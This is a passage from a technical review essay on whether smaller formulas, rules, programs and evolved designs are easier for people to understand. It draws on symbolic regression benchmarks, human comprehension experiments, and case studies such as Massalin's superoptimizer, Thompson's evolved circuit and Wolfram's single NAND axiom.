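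An engineer who works with frequency spectra might still find the cosine sum meaningful. They might notice that the weights cluster around a frequency of 6 and infer that the system oscillates at about that frequency and loses energy.

Units can have a similar effect. The SRBench update by Aldeia and colleagues includes Kepler's six planets among its 24 datasets. Of the formulas on the front that its 25 programs produced, the one nearest to Kepler's law in size and accuracy was

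1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

The formula has ten nodes and an R² of 1.00. It uses tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1, so the predicted period can never exceed a fixed limit. That limit is about 37 years if we convert it back to years using the average and spread of all six planets, but Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the Sun.

The odd form is probably partly due to how the benchmark prepares its data, which is to standardise every variable by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. In the original units, Kepler's law is a^1.5, which has three nodes. In standardised units it becomes roughly 0.57(a + 0.93)^1.5 − 0.71, which has nine. The search therefore has to find a formula three times as large for the same law, and a physicist would have to undo the scaling before she could recognise it.

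### Using the front in a review

A front shows a reviewer how much accuracy each simpler formula loses and lets her choose among them, whereas a single score would make that choice for her. On the Kepler front, replacing a√a with 2.85a removes one node but raises the typical error from about 0.05 years to about 2 years. That error may be acceptable for a rough estimate, but not for planning a space mission.

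Extra accuracy is sometimes suspicious. In the SRBench update, the accepted equations for some laws fit imperfectly because the original measurements were noisy. Aldeia and colleagues warn that a longer formula that fits such data better has often just fitted the noise. The programs they tested almost never found a formula that was both smaller and more accurate than the accepted equation.

But each point on the front comes with only two numbers, its error and its size, and a program can calculate both without a human reader. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that a small size does not guarantee the right formula. They ran 15 programs on 50 tasks for which they knew the right formula, and scored "minimality" by dividing the size of the right formula by the size of the program's formula, up to a maximum of 1. A program that always returned a single constant would therefore score 1.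 A program called JAXSR scored 75 out of 100 for minimality but only 32 for how closely its formulas matched the right ones. Another, uDSR, scored 51 for minimality and 41 for matching. The most accurate program, iMCTS, scored 78 for its fit to ordinary test data and 42 for matching. De Franca and colleagues had an expert rate some of the formulas in their benchmark instead of relying on size alone.

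The front also excludes some formulas that are easier to read than the ones it keeps. If rewriting a formula more clearly adds a node, the new version has the same errors but a larger size, so the old one dominates it. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give an example, although they use it to make a point about search. With only addition, multiplication and squaring, x⁴ + x³ takes five operations, while the equivalent x²(x² + x) takes four. A front would keep the second and discard the first, even though most readers could more easily tell from the first that the function is a polynomial of degree four.

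A reviewer can get around this because rewriting a formula doesn't make it less accurate. She can use the front to decide how much error to accept, then expand the chosen formula, restore its original units and name its parts, at whatever length makes it clearest. This works only if someone can name the formula's parts.

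## Experiments on whether smaller formulas, rules and programs are easier to understand

To find out whether size predicts understanding, researchers have to show people formulas, rules or programs of different sizes and test what people can do with them. Such experiments have mostly tested whether people could remember a formula or work out an output.

### Writing formulas down from memory

In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data for classification*, Icke and Rosenberg (2012) showed 20 people 25 formulas, one at a time in random order, for 10 seconds each. All 20 had a graduate degree or were studying for one, in fields ranging from physics to accounting. After seeing each formula, they wrote it down from memory and rated how hard it had been to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult).

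The formulas had between 2 and 19 nodes, and their variables had no meaning. Size explained 79% of the variation in the median ratings. The number of operations explained about as much (80%), and tree depth explained less (65%). Every formula with up to seven nodes had a median rating of 0.3 or lower, and at least 16 people wrote it down correctly. Nobody correctly wrote down the formulas with 16 and 17 nodes.

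This is good evidence that size matters, but formulas of similar size could still differ a lot.

| Formula | Nodes | Median difficulty | Correct, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(x) + log(y) − log(t) − log(x) | 11 | 0.375 | 12 |
| ((t × x) / u) − ((y − z) / x) | 11 | 0.625 | 2 |
| log((√t × √u) + (x × (t + u))) | 12 | 0.75 | 6 |
| (t × x) + (u × y) + (z × y) + (x × u) + (t × z) | 19 | 0.637 | 2 |

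The first two formulas are the same size, but six times as many people remembered the first, which consists of four short, similar pieces. Its first and last terms also cancel out, so a program that simplified formulas before counting would count 5 nodes in it instead of 11.

Of the last two formulas, people rated the 12-node logarithm harder to understand than the 19-node sum, but more of them could write it down from memory (6 versus 2). Perhaps they saw at once that the longer formula was a sum of products and then forgot which variables went together. With only 20 participants, the difference in recall could also be chance. Across all 25 formulas, the ratings correlated strongly (0.94) with how often people made mistakes.

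Icke and Rosenberg also fitted an equation that predicts the ratings from four features: the formula's size, the depth of its tree, and the number and average size of its "blocks", the sub-expressions that a reader can tell apart. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.96. The predicted difficulty rises with size and depth and falls with the number of blocks.

This equation gives the 19-node sum a difficulty of 0.76 and the 12-node logarithm 0.70. The order is still wrong, but the equation comes closer than a straight line based on size alone, which gives 0.91 and 0.58. The equation has five adjustable numbers and the team had only 25 formulas, so it may predict less well for new formulas.

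### Formulas that are close in size

The 79% figure comes from comparing formulas as different as log(x) and a sum of five products. A complexity penalty is often used to choose between formulas much closer in size. Icke and Rosenberg published the results for every formula, so we can take every pair of formulas that differ in size and count how often the longer one was harder. The remaining pairs in each row are ties.

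| Difference in size | Pairs | Longer one rated harder | Longer one rated easier | Fewer people recalled the longer one | More people recalled the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 29 | 21 | 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 2 to 4 nodes | 82 | 70 | 9 | 64 | 12 |
| 5 or more nodes | 163 | 160 | 2 | 161 | 0 |

When two formulas differ by at least five nodes, the larger one is almost always harder to understand. When they differ by one node, the larger one is rated harder in 21 of 29 cases and is harder to recall in only 16. Choosing the smaller formula is still better than guessing, but it would often mean choosing the one that people found harder.

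Each extra node added about 0.05 to the difficulty rating, while formulas of the same size differed by as much as 0.25. Other features of a formula can therefore matter as much as five nodes. They are unlikely to make the smaller of two formulas the harder one when the difference in size is large, but much more likely to when it is small.

This casts doubt on treating slightly smaller formulas as more interpretable. GESR's formulas, for example, averaged 22.0 nodes, compared with 24.8 for its closest competitor. Icke and Rosenberg's formulas were all shorter than these, so their results don't show how much a difference of 2.8 nodes matters at this size. If readers respond to percentage differences, the gap is about as large as the one between 8 and 9 nodes.

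Ten seconds is also a very short time to study a formula. People who can't remember 17 symbols after ten seconds may understand them well after ten minutes with the formula in front of them. Memory limits could therefore make size look more important than it would be in a design review.

### A difficulty score fitted to people's answers

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* uses people's answers to estimate the difficulty of different features, instead of assuming that every node is equally hard. Marco Virgolin and three colleagues recruited 334 people through university departments, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas, giving 2,672 answers in total.

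Four of the eight questions tested simulatability, for example by asking for the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is the cosine of 3.14, which is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. The other four tested decomposability, for example by asking whether a formula is always defined as one variable moves through a range.

Participants also said how confident they were in each answer, on a four-point scale. The team grouped formulas with the same features and multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After dropping groups with fewer than ten answers, they had 73 data points. They then fitted this equation, in which a higher score means that a formula is more interpretable:

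score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n_o is the number of operations, and n_nao is the number of non-arithmetic operations, such as sines and square roots. The last term, n_naoc, is the number of times one non-arithmetic operation applies directly to the result of another, as in sin(cos x).

The table shows how much three changes would lower the score.

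| Change to a formula | Extra nodes | Reduction in score |
|---|---|---|
| Add another variable, as in "+ x" | 2 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Add a sine that isn't directly nested with another function | 1 | 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 = 4.1 |
| Add a sine directly inside another function | 1 | 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 + 4.5 = 8.6 |

By this measure, one nested sine has the same weight as nine or ten additions. A node count would instead give a single addition twice the weight of the sine, because the addition also brings in a variable.

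The equation explained about 55% of the variation in scores among formulas that the team had not used to fit it. Size and the number of operations usually rise together, so their separate weights are uncertain. The much larger weights on functions are more informative, but they may partly reflect the questions, since a sine is much harder to work out in one's head than with a calculator.

Multiplying by confidence also makes the score harder to interpret. A formula scores 30 if 90% of people answer correctly but their rescaled confidence averages one third. Another formula scores 50 if half of them answer correctly and all are certain. In Xuan and colleagues' study, confidence was a poor guide to what an explanation left out, so a reviewer might reasonably prefer the first formula.

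We can apply the equation to Icke and Rosenberg's formulas, although Virgolin's survey didn't include logarithms. It gives the 19-node sum of products 70.8 and the 12-node logarithm 63.0, which agrees with the ratings but not with recall. It ranks the two 11-node formulas in the wrong order, giving the sum of logarithms 59.8 and the combination of fractions 74.4, although people rated the sum of logarithms as easier and remembered it far more often. The equation subtracts points for each of the four logarithms, even though they follow an obvious pattern.

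Both experiments' results may hold for the tasks tested. Repeated logarithms are easy to remember but tedious to calculate. The ranking of two formulas can therefore depend on what the reader has to do with them, which is a problem for any single complexity score.

### Searching with the fitted score

Virgolin and his colleagues then built their equation into a genetic programming search. One version searched for formulas with low error and a high interpretability score, and the other searched for formulas with low error and few nodes. They ran each version 50 times on 13 datasets.

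The version with the new score often found longer formulas with fewer non-arithmetic operations, and it usually found more accurate ones. On a dataset on aircraft wing noise, for instance, its formulas near the accurate end of the front typically had 13 nodes and a test error of 0.519. The version that minimised size typically found formulas with 5 nodes and an error of 0.586.

The team thinks the new score improved accuracy by keeping a wider variety of formulas in the search. The score depends on four features instead of one, so fewer formulas dominate each other. The result is useful for search, but it isn't evidence that people understand the formulas better.

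The team inspected the formulas itself and judged the most complex ones from the new search to be at least as easy to interpret as those from the old one. Nobody tested the new formulas on another group of people. Such a test would be important because the search looks for formulas with high scores, and the scoring equation left almost half of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Some formulas could score well despite being hard to understand, because the equation doesn't measure what makes them difficult.

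### One expert's trust in epidemic models

In part of a 2022 symbolic regression competition, programs produced formulas from real data to predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York State (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*). Maimuna Majumder, an infectious disease expert and co-author of the paper, rated each program's most accurate formulas by how much she agreed with the statement "I trust this model", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

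The competition is closer to real use than asking volunteers to memorise meaningless variables. The winning program, uDSR, produced a fairly simple linear formula with one interaction between variables, and the organisers considered it plausible. However, we can't tell from the competition whether the formula's small size made it trustworthy.

Majumder saw each formula alongside its accuracy and simplicity scores, plots of its predictions and the name of the program. She might have trusted a formula more because it was rated simple. The formulas also differed in accuracy, variables and structure, so even hiding the simplicity scores wouldn't have isolated the effect of size.

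The published results are harder still to interpret because the final score was the harmonic mean of her ratings, accuracy and simplicity, which gives extra weight to low values. For example, if two programs each receive 4 out of 8 for both accuracy and trust, but one gets 2 for simplicity and the other gets 8, their final scores are 3.0 and 4.8, even though the expert trusts both equally.

In a better experiment, several epidemiologists would see the same function written in shorter and longer forms, without simplicity scores, and try to predict what the formula does or find a mistake in it. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was difficult even for an expert, who first had to decide what made a model interpretable to her. She also had no practical way to compare every pair of models.

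### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested different kinds of complexity separately, using decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. Participants read rules about what an alien likes to eat or which medicine it needs. Because the aliens were invented, participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

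Each participant did three kinds of task. In simulation, they worked out a recommendation from the rules. In verification, they checked whether a suggested recommendation was right. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would alter the answer.

Lage and colleagues varied three kinds of complexity:

- **Size:** The rules had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's output.
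- **New concepts:** The rules used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions, which the team called cognitive chunks. Some versions gave each combination a name and defined it separately, while others wrote it out in full inside the rules.
- **Repetition:** The facts about the alien appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times in the rules.

The team recruited 900 people online and ran six experiments, one for each kind of complexity in each setting. It analysed the results of 367 people and excluded the others, mostly because they failed the practice questions. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on how long people took to answer correctly.

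| Change | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more new concept | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −13.0 s | −7.9 s |
| One more repetition | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

New concepts had the largest effect, followed by size. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 8 or 9. The effect of new concepts was significant in both settings, the effect of size in only one, and the effect of repetition in neither. People's difficulty ratings followed a similar pattern.

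A generator that measured complexity only by line count would therefore not account for the feature that slowed people down most. It might even introduce a concept that saves a few lines but takes longer to learn than those lines would have taken to read.

Lage and colleagues were surprised that people answered faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions than when the rules used a name for it. In principle, a name should help by letting people treat the combination as one chunk. But a newly defined name may just give the reader something else to look up, especially if it appears only a few times. An engineer who has worked with amplifiers for years doesn't have to look up the word "amplifier", so these results are weak evidence about familiar names. The team suggests testing whether the result changes when people know the concept or use it more often.

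None of the three kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. The team had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and thinks participants compensated for harder rules by taking more time. In a design review with a fixed deadline, the same difficulty might lead to more mistakes instead.

The ranking of the three kinds of complexity is also based on few examples. The team wrote one decision set for each combination of settings and changed only its terms between tasks. An unusually awkward set of rules could therefore have influenced the result, and the similar findings in the two settings don't rule this out because both used the same logic.

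### The same logic as a table, a tree or text

Size comparisons are harder to interpret when designs use different formats. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011). Business students with no previous experience of any of these formats classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

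In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues summarise the results as showing that people answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models slowed people down and lowered their accuracy and confidence. Both size and format therefore mattered, but a count of conditions or symbols would capture only size.

The layout of the decision tables probably made them easier to use. The study used single-hit tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case, so a reader who finds a match can stop looking. A list of rules may contain the same logic but require the reader to search for the relevant rule. Engineers who already know a format might not share beginners' preferences.

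Piltaver and colleagues studied format and size in more detail with 18 students and teaching assistants at the University of Rijeka. The participants used decision trees that classified animals by features such as milk, feathers and fins. The trees had 3 to 10 leaves (the endpoints that name a class of animal). They classified animals, explained what would change a classification, checked statements, looked for unusual properties and rated the trees.

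The number of leaves correlated at 0.95 with how hard people said a tree was to comprehend. Its correlation with the time they took to answer correctly was only 0.42 to 0.66, depending on the task. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the number of leaves accounts for, which is about 90% for the ratings but only 17% to 44% for the times.

The ratings could still be right despite this difference, because they concerned the whole tree, while each timed question might need only a small part of it. Question depth, the number of steps to the deepest leaf needed for the answer, predicted performance better than the number of leaves did. Its correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.94.

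One of the trees, which has seven leaves, shows why. Its first question is whether the animal gives milk. If it does, it is a mammal and the reader can stop. Otherwise, the next questions are about feathers and then fins. Of the 101 animals in the dataset, 41 are classified after one question, 20 after two, 13 after three and 27 after five, an average of about 2.5 questions. A tree with the milk question last could have the same number of leaves, but the reader would need more questions to classify mammals, the most common class.

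The team also asked participants to compare trees side by side on a scale from 1 (equally comprehensible) to 4 (one much more comprehensible).

| Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diagram or plain text, same tree | 3.72 |
| 4 leaves or 10 leaves | 2.89 |
| Meaningful or meaningless names, same tree | 2.44 |
| Ordered or scrambled branches, same tree | 1.89 |

People saw a larger difference between a diagram and a text version of the same tree than between trees with 4 and 10 leaves. A penalty on the number of leaves would be the same for the diagram and the text. These are only opinions from 18 people, but they are consistent with the function-structure study, in which everyday words helped students more than smaller diagrams did.

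Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) followed this up in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* with 98 questions and 69 participants, including both beginners and experts in data mining. Question depth was again the most important influence. The team proposed replacing simple leaf counts with weighted sums that account for the path to each leaf.

Path length is a more sensible measure than total size when a reader wants to trace one case. It is less useful for a safety reviewer who has to check every case. A branch that handles one animal in a hundred adds almost nothing to the average path length, but the reviewer still has to find any fault on it.

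### Metrics for computer programs

Programs are a harder test because readers rely on names, comments and knowledge of existing code as well as the program's structure. A short program can also be obscure. The 15-character expression `^(?=.*\d).{8,}$` checks whether a password has at least eight characters and contains a digit, but someone who doesn't know the notation would probably find a few lines of ordinary code much easier to understand.

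Software engineers have many ways to measure complexity. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) compared 121 metrics with how well 50 students and 13 professional developers understood 50 pieces of Java code. It measured understanding in several ways, including people's own ratings and their answers to questions about the code.

None of the 121 metrics, including those that engineers use for complexity and readability, captured understanding on its own. Combining metrics improved the predictions somewhat, but not enough to make them useful in practice.

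Another team reanalysed data from an earlier stage of this research, in which 46 people each studied up to eight pieces of code. The team found small but significant correlations between understanding and some features of the code, including its syntax and documentation. A model that combined several features could distinguish understandable code from the rest slightly better than chance. The metrics are still far too weak for a reviewer to rely on when choosing between two programs.

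Even these modest relationships may not hold for other readers. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an experiment that had linked some properties of source code to understanding. The replication used the same code but tested Bachelor's students in a different country instead of Master's students, and it found no such link. The two groups may have differed in training or experience, or the original result may have been a coincidence.

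Complexity measures look much worse in these results than in Icke and Rosenberg's, perhaps partly because the materials differed. Icke and Rosenberg's formulas had no meaningful names, comments or calls to other software, so a reader's knowledge could make less difference. The formulas also varied almost tenfold in size, and the analysis used the median rating from 20 people, which hides most of the differences between readers. Averaging had a similar effect in the molecule-copying study by Vierlboeck and colleagues, where graph energy predicted average times much better than individual ones.

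A measure that correlates highly with average difficulty can still be useful to an organisation that writes for many readers, but it is less useful to a company whose only available reviewer knows some kinds of circuit well and others hardly at all.

### Experts and fault finding

These experiments suggest that, within one format, a generator can reasonably treat a design with 5 parts as easier to follow than a similar one with 50. They give it little reason to prefer 22 parts to 25, particularly if the smaller design nests its operations more deeply or uses less familiar parts. The evidence is weaker for programs than for formulas and rules.

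Few participants resembled the expert who would have to approve a generated design. Majumder judged models in her own field, but she was only one person and the competition measured her trust. Some participants in the larger tree survey were experts in data mining, but they answered questions about animals. Most of the other studies used students or volunteers, often with materials designed to make specialist knowledge irrelevant. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of size, but it excludes the kind of knowledge an engineer would use to recognise a circuit.

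The tasks also differ from a safety review. Lage and colleagues asked people whether a recommendation followed from the rules, and Piltaver and colleagues asked whether a tree agreed with a statement. Participants knew exactly what to check and could answer correctly without judging whether the rules themselves were safe. None of these experiments measured how well people found faults planted in a design.

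Researchers could test a complexity penalty directly by giving engineers two designs that do the same job and differ by only a few parts, planting the same kind of fault in some copies of each, and comparing how many faults the engineers find and how many false alarms they raise. Lage and colleagues say that future work needs to connect simulation tasks to practical ones such as finding errors. Nobody has yet measured whether a generator that removes three parts from a circuit to make it "more interpretable" helps the people who will review it.

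## Small designs that experts could not explain

The experiments on formulas, rules and programs mostly gave non-specialists a few seconds or minutes with each item. Specialists have studied a handful of machine-made designs for much longer. These cases can show what makes a small design hard to understand, but not how often small designs are opaque, because people remember them for being strange. Two of them, a four-instruction program and a one-line axiom, came from searches for the smallest possible answer. Researchers removed unneeded parts from the other two, an electronic circuit and a collection of physics instruments, after the search.

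### A four-instruction program

A superoptimizer looks for the shortest sequence of machine instructions that does a given job. The one Massalin described in *Superoptimizer* (1987) tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on. It ran each candidate on a few inputs and discarded it at the first wrong answer. Testing 50,000 candidates per second, it could reach 12-instruction programs in several hours.

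One program the superoptimizer found computes the sign of a number x: −1 if x is negative, 0 if it is zero and 1 if it is positive. The obvious program checks whether x is above zero and then whether it is below. A compiler turned this into nine instructions, and Massalin thought clever programmers could manage six. The superoptimizer's program has four. They use two registers (storage locations for one number each), called A and B. A starts with x, B can start with any value, and the answer ends up in B.

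The instructions also use the carry flag, a bit that becomes 1 when an addition overflows the register or a subtraction borrows, and 0 otherwise. Each instruction updates the flag, and all but the first also read it.

| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add A to itself | A = −10, carry = 1 | A = 0, carry = 0 | A = 10, carry = 0 |
| 2. Subtract B and the carry from B | B = −1, carry = 1 | B = 0, carry = 0 | B = 0, carry = 0 |
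| 3. Replace A with 0 − A − carry | A = 9, carry = 1 | A = 0, carry = 0 | A = −10, carry = 1 |
| 4. Add B and the carry to B | B = **−1** | B = **0** | B = **1** |

The first instruction sets the carry when x is negative because the computer marks negative numbers with a leading 1, and doubling pushes that bit out of the register.

Anyone who can add can simulate this program, but explaining what each instruction is for is much harder. The third instruction negates A, but the program never uses the negated number, only the carry from the subtraction. The carry flag means "x is negative" after the first instruction and "x is not zero" after the third. The flag serves more than one purpose, like the car body that also carries current, and an instruction count doesn't include the flag.

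In a one-paragraph explanation of the program, Massalin wrote that the third instruction sets the carry if and only if A was not zero. If this refers to what A holds at that point, it is wrong for one value of x. Doubling −2,147,483,648, the lowest number that fits in the register, leaves A at 0. By Massalin's rule, the carry would then be 0 and the program would return −2. It actually returns −1, because the carry from the second instruction is still 1, so the third computes 0 − 0 − 1, which requires a borrow and sets the carry.

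The program is therefore correct, but the explanation doesn't show why it works for this input. Massalin's tests of the sign function ran from −1,024 to 1,024, so they didn't include this input either. Massalin had stopped using a full logical check, which needed too much memory for most programs of interest, and inspected the results by hand instead. Massalin calls this "not difficult" for programs of 4 to 13 instructions and reports no incorrect ones. Cox (2008), in *Superoptimizer*, also says that a person can check such programs analytically. That seems right, but a reviewer could easily accept the one-paragraph explanation without noticing the exception, and in another program such an exception might be a bug.

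Code like this becomes easier to understand with practice. The first two instructions together extract the sign of a number, and Massalin found the same pair in a program for absolute values. A programmer who has learned the pair can read it as one chunk. Massalin hoped to compile a list of such idioms.

Another program uses six instructions to convert a two-digit decimal number, stored with four bits per digit, into ordinary binary. Three of the instructions subtract the same quantity. For example, 47 is stored as 4 × 16 + 7 = 71, and the program subtracts 8 three times to get 47. The instructions look arbitrary without the algebra Massalin used to explain them. If the digits are H and L, the stored value is 16H + L, and subtracting 2H three times gives 10H + L.

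### A circuit that depends on its chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The circuit occupies a 10 × 10-cell corner of a reconfigurable chip. The chip's memory controls what each cell does and which neighbours it connects to, and specifying the whole corner takes 1,800 bits.

An evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 50 circuits, loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored how much its response differed between the tones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. Thompson was busy with another project while the search ran, so it took none of his working time.

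The task was difficult because the chip had no clock or timing components. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 0.1 or 1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than its cells' response time.

The algorithm had no complexity penalty, but most of the cells were unnecessary. Thompson first removed everything without a path to the output from the circuit diagram, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then looked for cells whose output he could hold constant without affecting the circuit's behaviour. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed, including some with no path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that they interacted with the rest of the circuit through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbours.

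He later worked with Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, to find out how the circuit measured time. They found that the output changes only when the input drops from high to low. Within 200 nanoseconds of that drop, the output is correct for the length of the pulse that just ended. But they could find no activity in the circuit during the pulse, which lasts 50,000 or 500,000 nanoseconds. The logic gates settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds.

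The two researchers tried several ways to resolve this:

- They measured power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse.
- They routed internal signals to outside pins, which sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working.
- They built a detector for pulses too short to see from outside, and it caught none.
- They simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, and neither version worked.

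They also traced the circuit's ancestry to the first version that responded to frequency at all. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which didn't respond. The change that made the circuit useful therefore doesn't appear in the diagram an engineer would normally study.

In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, Layzell (1998) complains that test equipment can reach only a small region of this kind of chip, and describes a test platform for research on evolved hardware.

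Thompson and Layzell found a partial explanation. The length of the pulse affects how one part of the circuit starts to oscillate afterwards, and they understood in detail how the rest of the circuit turns that difference into a steady output. The cells with no path to the output sit on or beside the routes of signals whose timing is critical, and adjust the delays of those signals. But Thompson and Layzell never identified what stores the length of the pulse. Their best guess was a slow change of charge in some unknown stray capacitance.

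The circuit is hard to understand mainly because its description leaves out the physics it depends on. The 1,800 bits completely specify the design in the chip's reference language, yet the same bits performed worse on another chip of the same model. When Thompson moved the circuit to a different part of the original chip, its score fell by about 7%. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range it had experienced during evolution, but made errors when he warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

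Engineers normally prevent this by following design rules. In digital circuits, for example, a signal may loop back to an earlier component only at set moments, so that every gate has time to settle and the logic diagram stays accurate. These rules can require extra parts. Thompson claims a human designer would probably have needed much more silicon for the same task, though he admits a genius might prove him wrong. If he is right, a penalty on part count would favour his circuit over one that an engineer could understand from its diagram.

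The analysis did address an important safety question, whether the circuit might work for weeks and then start to misbehave, which brief tests can't rule out. Although Thompson and Layzell didn't know how the timing worked, they considered such long-term faults highly unlikely because the circuit returns to the same stable logic state each time the input goes high.

### One line that implies all of logic

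Boolean algebra is the algebra of true and false. Wolfram, in *Who Can Understand the Proof?*, discusses an equation from which all its laws follow:

((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

The dot stands for NAND. The equation has 15 symbols, counting variables, dots and the equals sign. The shortest single axiom previously known in terms of NAND had 105. In *Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra*, McCune, Veroff and colleagues (2002) proved that no such axiom can have fewer than 15 symbols.

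The equation is easy to verify. If c is 0, both halves of the left side are 1, and the NAND of two ones is 0. If c is 1, the halves reduce to "a and b" and "not a", which can't both be 1, so their NAND is 1.

The hard part is showing that every other law follows from the equation. Wolfram's software does this in 307 steps. He printed a version in his 2002 book, using 4-point type to fit it on two pages. In *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding* (2018), he said that anyone could generate the proof in under a minute and easily verify each step, but that this left open why the result was true.

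To make the problem more manageable, Wolfram concentrated on one consequence of the axiom, a·b = b·a, meaning that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Even this proof takes 104 steps. Each step combines two earlier results, so the proof can reuse its own lemmas. Without that reuse, it would take 83,314 applications of the axiom.

Wolfram tried to find a more readable version of the proof. He looked for common combinations of NANDs to name, but he didn't think naming them would make the proof shorter or clearer. He then had the software prove 1,341 short theorems from the axiom, hoping to find lemmas that many of the proofs used. All the proofs shared 49 lemmas, many of them long. Treating those lemmas as given cut the proof of a·b = b·a to 51 lemmas, but it seemed no easier to understand. He also asked the language models available in January 2025 for help, and they wrote false proofs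 or vague essays.

He reports that nobody has made much headway with the proof in 25 years, and he doubts that a humanly understandable version exists. His difficulty is only weak evidence that none exists. His software doesn't always find the shortest proof, and it most often took four steps to reach lemmas that he knew were two steps away. A new concept might also replace a hundred small steps, as has happened before in mathematics.

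These designs are hard to understand because deriving their consequences takes many steps, even though the designs can be stated briefly. This resembles Bennett's logical depth, although nobody has shown that a short derivation is impossible.

A slightly longer set of axioms makes part of that route unnecessary. According to McCune and colleagues, Veroff had already shown that these two equations are enough:

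- a·b = b·a
- (a·b)·(a·(b·c)) = a

Together they have 18 symbols, three more than Wolfram's axiom, but the reader no longer has to derive the law that took 104 steps to prove. A penalty on total symbols would still be lower for the single axiom. A penalty on the number of operations would be the same for both versions, because each uses six NANDs.

Two axioms of the same length may also differ in how much work it takes to derive results from them. McCune and colleagues proved that another 15-symbol equation is a single axiom, and a·b = b·a is the 20th line that their program derived from it. The Lean community's *Minimal Sheffer stroke axioms for Boolean algebra*, a version for proof-checking software, condenses some steps and proves the same result after ten numbered lemmas, which a patient reader could work through in an afternoon. The comparison with Wolfram's 104 steps is rough, because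 the programs count steps differently and McCune's team also used software to shorten proofs.

### Gravitational-wave detectors with the clutter removed

Gravitational waves stretch and squeeze space very slightly as they pass. The best-known detectors split a laser beam, send the halves down two long arms, and compare them when they return. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) describes a program that searched for better arrangements of such instruments, and presents 50 designs as superior. These designs are published in an online collection called the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo.

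The choice of components is mostly discrete, since a mirror is either present or absent. The team turned this into a continuous problem, which a computer can solve by making many small adjustments. One general way to do this is to put a mirror in every possible position and let its reflectivity vary between 0 and 1. A mirror with a reflectivity of 0 lets all the light through, as if it were absent. A search like this can end with many components that do little or nothing.

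Pruning removes such components. The paper reports that pruning and interpretable representations helped the researchers work out the principles behind their designs and connect them to known physics. They also found ideas that, as far as they know, nobody had explored before. This is the team's own account of what it understood. A better test would be to have researchers who weren't involved try to explain the designs.

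Removing parts therefore seems to have made these designs easier to understand, whereas Thompson's circuit stayed mysterious after he ruled out two thirds of its cells. One likely reason is that physicists know what a mirror does to light, so once the idle components are gone, they can reason about the rest from familiar laws. In Thompson's circuit, an engineer couldn't infer what a cell was doing from its logic function, so removing the idle cells showed which ones mattered but not why.

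Pruning a finished design also avoids the function sharing that a complexity penalty can encourage during the search. If an engineer deletes idle parts without optimising the design again, the remaining parts keep the same functions.

The engineer still has to decide which parts are idle, and the answer depends on the test. Thompson's automatic procedure wrongly ruled out some cells because holding any one of them constant had too small an effect to measure. Together they had a noticeable effect, but he had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the occasional errors. Parts that matter only in an emergency would be even easier to delete by mistake.

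### Whether such designs are rare or become clear with study

A defender of complexity penalties could reply that these cases are rare, and that most small designs become clear once somebody studies them properly.

We don't know how rare opaque small designs are, because nobody has counted them. Thompson's experiment was unusual in allowing feedback that ordinary design rules forbid, and the manufacturer later discontinued the chip family he used. But Massalin describes convoluted logic as typical of superoptimized programs. This makes sense, because a search for the shortest program considers every possible instruction sequence, and programmers are familiar with very few of them. Opaque results may therefore be common when a generator makes designs as small as possible, and uncommon when it only mildly penalizes the size of designs built from conventional parts.

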